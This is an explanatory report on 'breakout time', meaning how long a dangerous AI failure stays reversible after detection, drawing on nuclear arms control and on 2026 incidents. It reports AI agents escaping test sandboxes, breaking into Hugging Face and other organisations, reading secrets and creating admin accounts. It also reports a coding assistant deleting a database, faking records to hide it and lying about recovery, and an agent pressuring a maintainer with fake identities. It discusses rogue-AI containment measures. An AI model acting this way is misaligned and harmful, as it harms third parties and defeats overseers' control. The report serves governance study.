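# Breakout time in AI governance: how long a dangerous AI failure stays reversible after it is detected, and what that means for regulation

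## What breakout time means and where the idea comes from

In AI governance, breakout time is how long a dangerous AI failure stays reversible after someone detects it. Such a failure could be an AI system copying itself onto computers its developer does not control, or many AI systems reacting to each other faster than their operators can step in. To reverse the failure, whoever detects it has to confirm it, choose a response and carry it out within the breakout time.

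The term comes from nuclear arms control, where governments have argued over it for more than a decade. Most of the difficulties with the AI version came up first in that debate.

### The nuclear measure

A country's nuclear breakout time is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power-reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Analysts base the amount needed for one bomb on the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in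 Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives this as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* gives about 27.

Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, complains that people use "breakout" inconsistently and separates two meanings. In the legal sense, a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In the other, a state reaches nuclear capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. AI governance has borrowed this second meaning, which compares how fast one party progresses with how fast everyone else can react.

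Analysts estimate breakout time from the number of centrifuges, their efficiency and arrangement, and the size and enrichment level of the existing stockpile. The stockpile matters because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association. A state that already holds 20 percent material has therefore done most of the enrichment work.

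The best-known use of the measure is in the 2015 agreement between Iran and a group of world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that preceded the final text, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least one year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, with only 5,060 of them enriching uranium, and reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies assessed that the deal had extended the breakout time from "a few months to about one year" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2021).

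According to the Congressional Research Service, Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the goal of a one-year breakout time was to leave enough time for an international response. If so, the negotiators started with how long other governments would need to act and worked back to the number of centrifuges.

The one-year breakout time shrank after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019. By March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025 and February 2026, and the Congressional Research Service calls the effect on enrichment unclear. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and has not been able to examine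 the damaged facilities since. Outsiders can therefore no longer tell how fast Iran could break out or how soon anyone would notice.

### What the nuclear measure leaves out

Critics object mainly that breakout time leaves out the work needed to turn enriched uranium gas into a bomb. Iran would still have to convert the gas, make a metal core, build the explosive system that compresses it and fit the device to a missile. In April 2022, a month after the one-week estimate, a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that Iran would need approximately a year for the weaponization steps. Reading "one week" as the time to a weapon would therefore understate it by a factor of about fifty.

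Leaving out weaponization matters for policy because others can also act during that time. The Institute for Science and International Security, in its *Response to Bulletin Iran article*, argued that weaponization would leave ample time for a military response. The Arms Control Association worries that a short breakout figure can be used to justify a strike, because it suggests that a state must be stopped before it has the uranium. There is still a case for ending the measure at uranium production. Weaponization is easier to hide and harder to quantify than enrichment, so uranium production may be the last stage that outsiders can watch with any confidence.

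The usual calculation also leaves out secret sites, because it assumes an open sprint at declared facilities. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015) criticizes a version in which the clock starts when Iran expels the inspectors and begins enriching for a bomb, and Iran then adds no centrifuges for a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) counted six states that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments (Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria). All six had worked in secret, and none had openly diverted declared material while under inspection. Crisis Group likewise calls it a misperception that breakout is Iran's most likely route, and expects a "sneak out" at a hidden facility instead. Six cases are few, and good inspections at declared sites may be why cheats went elsewhere, but the cases do show that violators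 don't always take the path that is easiest to measure.

When a state expels inspectors, the expulsion alerts other countries, and they have nearly the whole breakout time to act. If it cheats secretly, part of that time passes before anyone knows. In a passage reposted by Middle East Transparent, the Institute for Science and International Security expected detection within a few weeks at worst, and perhaps on the same day, if Iran diverted uranium under IAEA safeguards. A three-week delay, for example, would use up a small part of a one-year breakout time but about a third of a two-month one. If the breakout time were one week, the state would have the uranium for a bomb two weeks before anyone detected the diversion.

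A last objection is that breakout time does not measure intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six, but American officials saw no decision to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association concludes that the figure measures only technical capacity. This objection is weaker for AI in some cases, because an accident can happen without anyone deciding to cause it.

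### The AI meaning, and four quantities

In cybersecurity, breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move into other systems after first gaining access to a network. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026).

The AI meaning differs from both of its relatives in starting at detection. To state it exactly takes two moments and four lengths of time. Onset is the moment a dangerous failure begins, whether or not anyone notices. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can restore the earlier state at a cost anyone would or could pay. The four lengths are these:

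- T, the time to irreversibility, runs from onset to the point of no return.
- D, the detection delay, runs from onset until someone able to raise the alarm notices the failure.
- B, the breakout time, is what remains: B = T − D. If B is zero or negative, detection comes too late.
- R, the response time, is the time people need to verify the alarm, decide what to do and carry it out.

People contain the failure only if R is shorter than B, or equivalently, if D + R is shorter than T. Saving a day on detection therefore helps as much as saving a day on response, as long as enough of T remains for the response to finish.

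Loss of control differs from the point of no return. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He plans a response only for the "extremely costly" cases. For the impossible ones, he proposes hardening infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control becomes costly but possible. A loss of control can therefore begin while there is still time to act, and the point of no return comes when recovery would take more than anyone is able or willing to commit.

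Researchers have described quantities similar to B under other names. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short phase in which a capable system has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet built backup infrastructure. The window opens when the system escapes, so B is the time left in it when someone detects the escape. Safety engineers have a category for missing this deadline. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists a potentially safe control action provided too late among the ways of losing control of a system. Gan (2026) makes a related calculation for states in *Agreements Have a Clock*, subtracting the delay in acting from the time a rival needs to catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time an actor would need to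 reach a given AI capability among its open research questions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a comparison that is easy to confuse with B, between the interval separating consequential changes to deployed AI systems and the time institutions need to assess and respond to each change. That comparison concerns the pace of change, whereas B is a countdown within a single failure and starts only after something has gone wrong. An institution can lag behind the pace of change for years without a disaster, since existing restrictions may already cover the new systems and a company can postpone deployment.

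### Three clocks that do not match

The three fields use one phrase for intervals with different beginnings and different ends.

| Field | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Corresponds most closely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | a state begins its sprint for weapons-grade uranium | it has enough for one bomb | T |
| Cybersecurity | an intruder first gains access | the intruder moves into another system | T |
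| AI governance | someone able to raise the alarm notices the failure | no available action can restore the earlier state at a payable cost | B |

A nuclear breakout time of one year and an AI breakout time of one year are therefore different amounts of warning. The nuclear figure overstates the time to act because it includes the weeks or months before anyone notices. It also understates that time because it ends at a stock of uranium, well before a usable weapon. The size of each error depends on the case, so no fixed correction turns a nuclear figure into a B. The cybersecurity figure has the same two problems. It includes any time before the defenders notice the intruder, and it ends when the intruder reaches a second machine, even though the defenders may still be able to expel them.

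### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of how long real failures would take. Suppose an AI system begins copying itself to rented servers, and after 30 days (T) the copies will be too numerous and scattered for anyone to remove. An engineer at a cloud company notices odd traffic on day 9 (D), which leaves 21 days (B) to respond. The company and the developer need 3 days to confirm the cause of the traffic, 5 to decide on a shutdown and 2 to carry it out, for a total of 10 days (R). They finish on day 19, with 11 days to spare.

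If the copies instead become irremovable after 7 days and everything else stays the same, the engineer still notices the traffic on day 9. B is then 7 − 9 = −2 days, meaning that detection comes two days after the point of no return. Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because even immediate detection would have left only 7 days for a response that takes 10.

With T at 15 days the failure has a different cause.

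| T | D | B | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 days | 21 days | 10 days | contained, 11 days to spare |
| 15 days | 9 days | 6 days | 10 days | detected in time, response 4 days too slow |
| 7 days | 9 days | −2 days | 10 days | detected too late |

In the 15-day case, the engineer's alarm comes early enough, but the organisations waste it by taking 5 days to make the decision. If they decided in a few hours, they would finish just in time.

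The table doesn't show that nobody knows T during a real incident. On day 9 the engineer sees the same traffic in all three cases. She may not know when the copying began either, in which case she cannot work out D, let alone B. Responders have to act on a guess about how much time they have, and can do the subtraction exactly only afterwards, if at all.

T can also change once people start responding. Cutting off some of the servers on day 10, before the investigation is complete, might slow the copying and delay the point of no return. Gruetzemacher separates accidental losses of control, which stop once people break the links between systems, from adversarial ones, in which the system adapts and works against the response. In an adversarial case, the system might bring the point of no return forward, and a visible investigation could itself reduce the time left.

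### From detection to intervention

The response in the example follows a standard order, which Sienicki and Sienicki give as detect, understand, decide and intervene. Detection ends D, and the other three steps make up R, with 3 days to understand, 5 to decide and 2 to intervene. Gruetzemacher uses a similar order of detection, verification, response and recovery. He splits the response into containment, which halts the incident, and threat neutralization, which removes its source.

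Only containment has to happen within B. Once people have cut the system off from the networks and computers it needs, they can take longer to find every copy, but they cannot skip that work. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralizing the threat returns everyone to where they were before containment. His example is a system that leaves dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end.

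The steps can also overlap or be skipped. An automated limit can cut a system's network access on a warning signal while people are still working out what the signal means, so R no longer includes the time they take to understand it and decide what to do. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a safety reading goes out of range. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than human decision cycles, and for those an automatic measure may be the only response that is fast enough. It still needs a sensor that picks up the right signal, so D is shorter but not zero.

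Other safeguards do not depend on detection. An AI system with permission to read a database but not to change it cannot corrupt the records directly. This kind of restriction works even where B would be negative, because it blocks the harmful action before there is anything to detect. But it blocks only that action. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same system may still do harm through people who act on its output, or through other software with wider permissions.

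## When the clock starts: detecting a dangerous failure

The detection delay D ends at detection, but people use that word for several different events, and these can lie weeks apart.

### Four events that people call detection

A *warning sign in testing* comes before any failure. Evaluators find that a model can do something dangerous, or see it misbehave under controlled conditions, and the developer can still decide not to use it. An *anomaly in use* is an unexplained alert or odd pattern in a running system, like the traffic the cloud engineer saw on day 9 of the invented example. A *confirmed failure* means investigators have worked out what the system did. *Notice to a decision-maker* comes when somebody who can order a shutdown hears of the failure. In a small company that may be the person who saw the alert, but news of a failure can take months to get from a company to a government.

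D, as defined here, ends when a person who could report the anomaly sees it. Confirming the anomaly and notifying a decision-maker are part of the response time R. A warning sign in testing is not part of the subtraction because it comes before onset. It gives people time to prevent a failure rather than reverse one.

Picking a later event as "detection" shortens B. In the invented case with a T of 30 days, counting from confirmation on day 12 would cut B from 21 days to 18. It would also cut R from 10 days to 7, because the three days of checking would count towards D instead, so the organisations would still have 11 days to spare.

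The result is wrong when someone measures B from one event and R from another. In the invented case with a T of 15 days, the response finished 4 days too late. If the company measured B from the anomaly (6 days) but counted only the 2 days it took to carry out the shutdown as R, it would report 4 days to spare. This mistake is easy to make because an incident log may contain an exact time for the shutdown order but only a vague one for the first odd signal.

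Confirmation is harder when investigators depend on the failing system for information. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a case from 2025. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its instructions forbade any changes, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. When the operators questioned it, the assistant falsely told them that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery. The fake records lengthened D, and the false answer made a reversible failure look irreversible.

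### The precursor gap

Where B would be very short or negative, a warning may be useful only if it comes before onset. AI companies look for such warnings by testing for a *precursor*, a milder capability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If the dangerous capability is copying itself across rented servers, a precursor might be setting up a single server when a person supplies the account. If the tests find no precursor, the developer assumes that it can safely keep training until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, found this reasoning spelled out in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies and implied in OpenAI's.

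The precursor gap is the time between the appearance of the precursor capability and the appearance of the dangerous one. For tests to give enough warning, the gap has to be longer than the interval between tests plus the time the developer needs to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the precursor appears the day after a test and nobody sees it until the next one. With a gap of six months and a test every two months (invented numbers again), the developer can count on at least four months' warning. With a gap of six weeks and the same testing schedule, the dangerous capability could appear before the next test.

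More frequent tests would fix that, if the developer knew how long the gap was. But its length in months depends on how fast the developer is improving its models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms, or better ways of using a finished model, can produce a dangerous capability without more computing power for training. A developer that schedules its tests by computing power alone could miss the new capability.

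There may also be no gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability if one underlying improvement causes both, and then no testing schedule gives any warning. Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate how often this would happen, but they argue that developers have no good grounds for assuming that capabilities arrive in a convenient order.

A test can miss a precursor that is present if the evaluators do not bring out the model's full ability. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5 percent of cases. A later project, Naptime, built better supporting software around the same model, which then succeeded in 71 percent of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A developer that had based its safeguards on the first result would have prepared for a much weaker system than the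 one it had.

A model might also do badly in a test on purpose, which Barnett and Thiergart treat as a possibility. IST says that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models often recognised when they were being tested and that covert behaviour fell when they did. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside the test, though it doesn't show that models conceal skills.

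Because of these weaknesses, a test can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger making this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that its models had reached the next capability threshold. Once a model has passed the precursor tests, those tests can provide no further warning. The developer then has to argue that the model is safe for some reason other than lacking the capability, or rely on noticing a failure after it starts.

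Barnett and Thiergart also note that tests before release can protect the public from people who would misuse a model, but may come too late if the model itself causes the harm. That kind of failure can begin during training or internal use, as the events of July 2026 showed.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, which act over many steps without a person directing each one, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an August technical report on the attack, OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying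 to solve their test tasks by finding the answers elsewhere.

The report describes several earlier signals. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden access.

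On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The software store crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt it. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents were back on the internet by a different route, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

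In this case the precursor came fairly early, when agents reached the internet without permission 46 days before they broke into another company. OpenAI staff saw it happen. By early July responders had also confirmed a serious failure in the software store. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents could have stopped the evaluations for good, but OpenAI says they did not yet understand what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

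D was close to zero if onset was 26 May and the internal team's observation counts as detection. It was eight days if we count from the first access to Hugging Face's data on 11 July to the alert that set off OpenAI's main response on 19 July, and eleven if we count from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. All three figures come from one incident and one set of records.

The alert of 19 July detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, about them. Hugging Face had already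 replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

The hours after the 19 July alert also show how much can happen within R. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of a machine underlying the software store and created a new administrator account. OpenAI blocked the evaluation entirely on 20 July, and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the model family involved. It then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

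Hugging Face was faster, though its exact D is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday 11 July. D was therefore between a few hours and about four days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that somebody could have seen this signal sooner.

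OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but it is the company's own reconstruction, and OpenAI got better at finding this behaviour once it knew what to look for. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the attack, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The account of the missed signals in May and June and the alert on 19 July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

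### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered the production systems of three organisations. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The incidents involved six runs in all, or about one in 23,500. In one of them, a software package that Claude had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. The State of AI, a news site, reports that, by Anthropic's account, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

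A fourth case took longer to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The cause was a misconfigured test environment, which had a live internet connection even though Claude's instructions described a simulation without one.

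On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Disclosure | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July | between 11 and 15 July | 16 July | by 16 July |
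| Hugging Face attack, from OpenAI's side | 8 July (agents reach the internet) | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July to Hugging Face; 21 July to the public | 19–20 July (evaluation stopped); 29 July (last model version shut down) |
| Australian Medicare files | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | – |
| Three Anthropic test breaches | April for the earliest | after 21 July | 30 July | runs already over |
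| Fourth Anthropic test breach | January | August | September | run already over |

Containment did not limit the damage in the Anthropic cases, because the runs had finished before anyone read the records. The damage stayed small because the models were trying to complete a test and stopped when it ended. If a system had tried to stay in those networks, a delay of three to eight months would have left it uncontained for that long.

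Disclosure by one company led to detection at another. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI connect its own evidence to the attack, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. If OpenAI had waited a month to go public, Anthropic's D would probably have been about a month longer. Rules on how soon companies must report incidents (covered later, with response times) can therefore shorten D at other companies.

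In one more incident, by contrast, detection came before the harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. It reported on 4 August that one of them, running on Claude Mythos 5, had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent could not finish without the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer saw through the attempt and refused.

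### What the incidents leave out

The table gives estimates of D and some parts of R. It gives no value for B, because T never ran out. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The copying of private data can't be undone, but the companies regained control of their systems in every case. These cases therefore give only a lower limit for T. The attack on Hugging Face was still reversible on 20 July, so its T was more than nine days. That limit applies only to agents that were trying to get test answers and made no lasting effort to survive.

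The table also includes only failures that somebody eventually found. It leaves out those that nobody has noticed, which have the longest detection delays. Anthropic's fourth incident was one of them until August. The true average D is therefore longer than the table's average, but nobody can calculate how much longer from the known cases.

Detection also depends on the kind of victim. IST notes that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI for its own defence, which probably made detection easier. IST expects failures to go unseen for much longer in places with little monitoring. Its example is a system for distributing humanitarian aid that optimises for speed of delivery and steadily neglects people who are hard to reach. That failure would not set off a security alert, and it may have no clear onset from which to count D.

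However, the incidents happened under unusually bad conditions for detection. IST found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all involved disabled safeguards, a route to the internet and no real-time monitoring. Customer products normally have more protection. When OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on a sample of the July runs, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. Detection might therefore be quicker in ordinary use, although there is also far more activity to search through.

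Human intruders offer a rough comparison. Security companies' equivalent of D is *dwell time*, the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the median at 11 days in *M-Trends 2025*, for intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves, 26 when an outsider told them, and 5 when the intruder told them, typically with a ransom demand.

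Hugging Face detected its intrusion faster than the typical victim of a human attack. OpenAI took eleven days, counted from the agents' return to the internet, which matches the median. The Medicare case and the Anthropic breaches took much longer to detect than even the 26-day median for intrusions reported by outsiders. None of the agents sent a ransom demand, which is the quickest way for victims to learn of an intrusion. Mandiant's medians, like the table of AI incidents, leave out anything that nobody detected.

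Even when D is similar, AI agents can be more dangerous than human attackers because they can run more attacks at once, without a person directing each one. Both can spread quickly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, and CrowdStrike's figures showed that human criminals can spread within the first hour. If detection takes 11 days, either kind of attacker will already have done almost all of its spreading.

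### A scale for warnings

Officials can find it hard to tell how alarmed to be when incidents are scattered and there is no agreed way to rank them. In February 2026, IST proposed a scale with five warning levels above a normal state, based on a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of military threats. IST lists seven behaviours to watch for, called indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and gradual drift from safe behaviour.

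| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with none of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
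| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, large-scale harm |

On 6 August IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 because they had reached real systems and shared one indicator, acquiring resources without permission. The rating is open to dispute because IST found three indicators in the AISI case (acquiring resources, deception and manipulation), and three in a single case is one of the conditions listed for Level 4. Level 2 makes sense only if Level 4 also requires the other conditions, such as widespread incidents and measurable harm.

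The rating also depended on what people knew that day. Anthropic's January breach and the Medicare access had already happened, but neither was public. Including them strengthens the case for Level 3, which requires a consistent pattern across different settings. Any rating on this scale is a minimum, and it lags behind events by the time it takes to detect and disclose them.

IST's levels rank how much evidence of trouble has built up, which helps in deciding how much to spend on monitoring, but they do not measure how much time is left. Level 5 applies once corrections no longer work, which is very near the point of no return and too late to serve as a warning. IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and if it does, Levels 3 and 4 would give officials time to act. If a single failure instead reached the point of no return within a few days of starting, the official rating could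 still be at Level 2 when it did.

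## When the clock ends: what makes an AI failure irreversible

The time to irreversibility, T, ends at the point of no return. None of the known incidents of 2026 reached that point, so researchers can describe it only from definitions, imagined scenarios and studies of emergency measures.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

The definition of loss of control introduced earlier, with recovery "either extremely costly or impossible", comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the wording "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a failure counted if people could recover from it with great difficulty. The new definition includes such failures. It also depends on how difficult recovery would be, rather than on whether anybody can see a way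 to recover.

Regaining control of an AI system doesn't undo the harm it caused. Even if engineers shut the system down within hours, they can't bring back people who died or make leaked secrets private again. If reversing a failure meant repairing all the damage, almost every serious failure would be irreversible from the start, leaving no breakout time. The "earlier state" in the definition of the point of no return therefore has to mean people's control over the system and whatever it was running.

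A permanent failure can be mild. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic". An example would be a self-copying program that nobody could ever eradicate but that only wasted a little electricity.

Gruetzemacher's plans for recoverable and unrecoverable failures differ because emergency responders can help only with the first kind, by taking away what the system runs on. He lists five things an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power.

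Where recovery would be impossible, people have to harden infrastructure before onset. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a robot that stops working unless equipment under human control keeps renewing its authorisation. The check is built into the hardware so that software cannot remove it. Another is a power station that people can always shut down by hand. An AI system that had taken over the factories would then still need something that people could withhold. Such hardening lengthens T, while an emergency plan shortens R. Gruetzemacher admits that his examples need much more technical detail, and that it is unclear which organisation could draw up the full list of protections.

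### Three degrees of loss of control

"Extremely costly" covers a wide range, and other definitions are even looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't mention recovery. Read literally, that includes a model that cheats on a test. To clarify what counts, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, graded scenarios that researchers had already described. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

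They graded these 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the failure harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and what it has already set going. For example, if an AI system had drawn two countries into bombing each other, switching it off would not end the war. Stix and colleagues compare an interruption to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

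| Degree | Damage | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | below about $1.4 billion | easy, at little or no cost | a coding assistant deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | from there up to an existential catastrophe | difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible | an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | the maximum | impossible | human extinction |

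The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues argue that failures as small as a Deviation should not count as loss of control.

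The taxonomy provides useful terms but does not measure persistence separately. Stix and colleagues had no data on how hard each scenario would be to interrupt, so they used the same dollar estimate for both scales, reasoning that longer-lasting harm costs more. Their graph therefore cannot show a failure that is devastating but quick to stop, or one that is minor but permanent. The ineradicable program that wastes a little electricity does not fit in the table, because it is too mild for Strict and too permanent for the other two degrees. Persistence is the scale that matters for breakout time, and nobody has yet measured it independently.

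The degrees also classify a failure by its outcome, which responders don't know while it is happening. Stix and colleagues accept that a failure can grow from one degree into the next, so one that first looks like a Deviation may become Bounded.

### The window after an escape

Gruetzemacher describes more concretely how recovery gets harder. He classifies hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how entrenched they are, meaning how widely they have spread and how deeply they are embedded in critical infrastructure. From this he identifies a "self-exfiltration window", the phase in which an escaped system still has no backup infrastructure.

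| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | Nuisance: resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | Swarm: simple copies on cloud servers and home devices, hard to remove because they are everywhere |
| Highly capable | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI: has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |

During the window, the response might affect only one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects the disruption to increase sharply after that. He argues that a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably copied itself or joined up with other systems, so it is unlikely to be in just two or three. How long the window would last depends on how fast systems can spread, which the next section covers.

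A failure may still be reversible after the window closes. Gruetzemacher classes an entrenched rogue AI as a case where recovery is possible but would require extreme sacrifices. B therefore depends on what people would accept to recover. It ends when the window closes if they would accept only the shutdown of one data centre, and later if they would accept cutting off a country's networks.

### Last-resort measures

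How much longer a failure stays reversible depends on whether the drastic measures would work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at three of them for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that a hostile AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened a catastrophe. He considered what the United States might be able to do alone, at short notice and with global effect.

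The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and he thinks nobody can know how well it would work on data centres without trying it. The damage to power grids could be enormous, and if the AI system survived on protected equipment, people would have wrecked the infrastructure they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

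Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but hospitals, banks, traffic control and factories all depend on it. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in a useful time, because there are more than a thousand exchange points, some 600 undersea cables and many private links. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because American organisations run most of its central servers. However, stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, which would add a day to R, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

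His third option is to send other AI programs after the hostile one. Some would multiply to use up the computing power it needs, and others would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer rates this as more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but no such programs exist yet. A program with enough freedom to defeat the hostile AI might also escape its makers' control. However, it could have whole data centres to run on, while the hostile AI would have to steal computing power.

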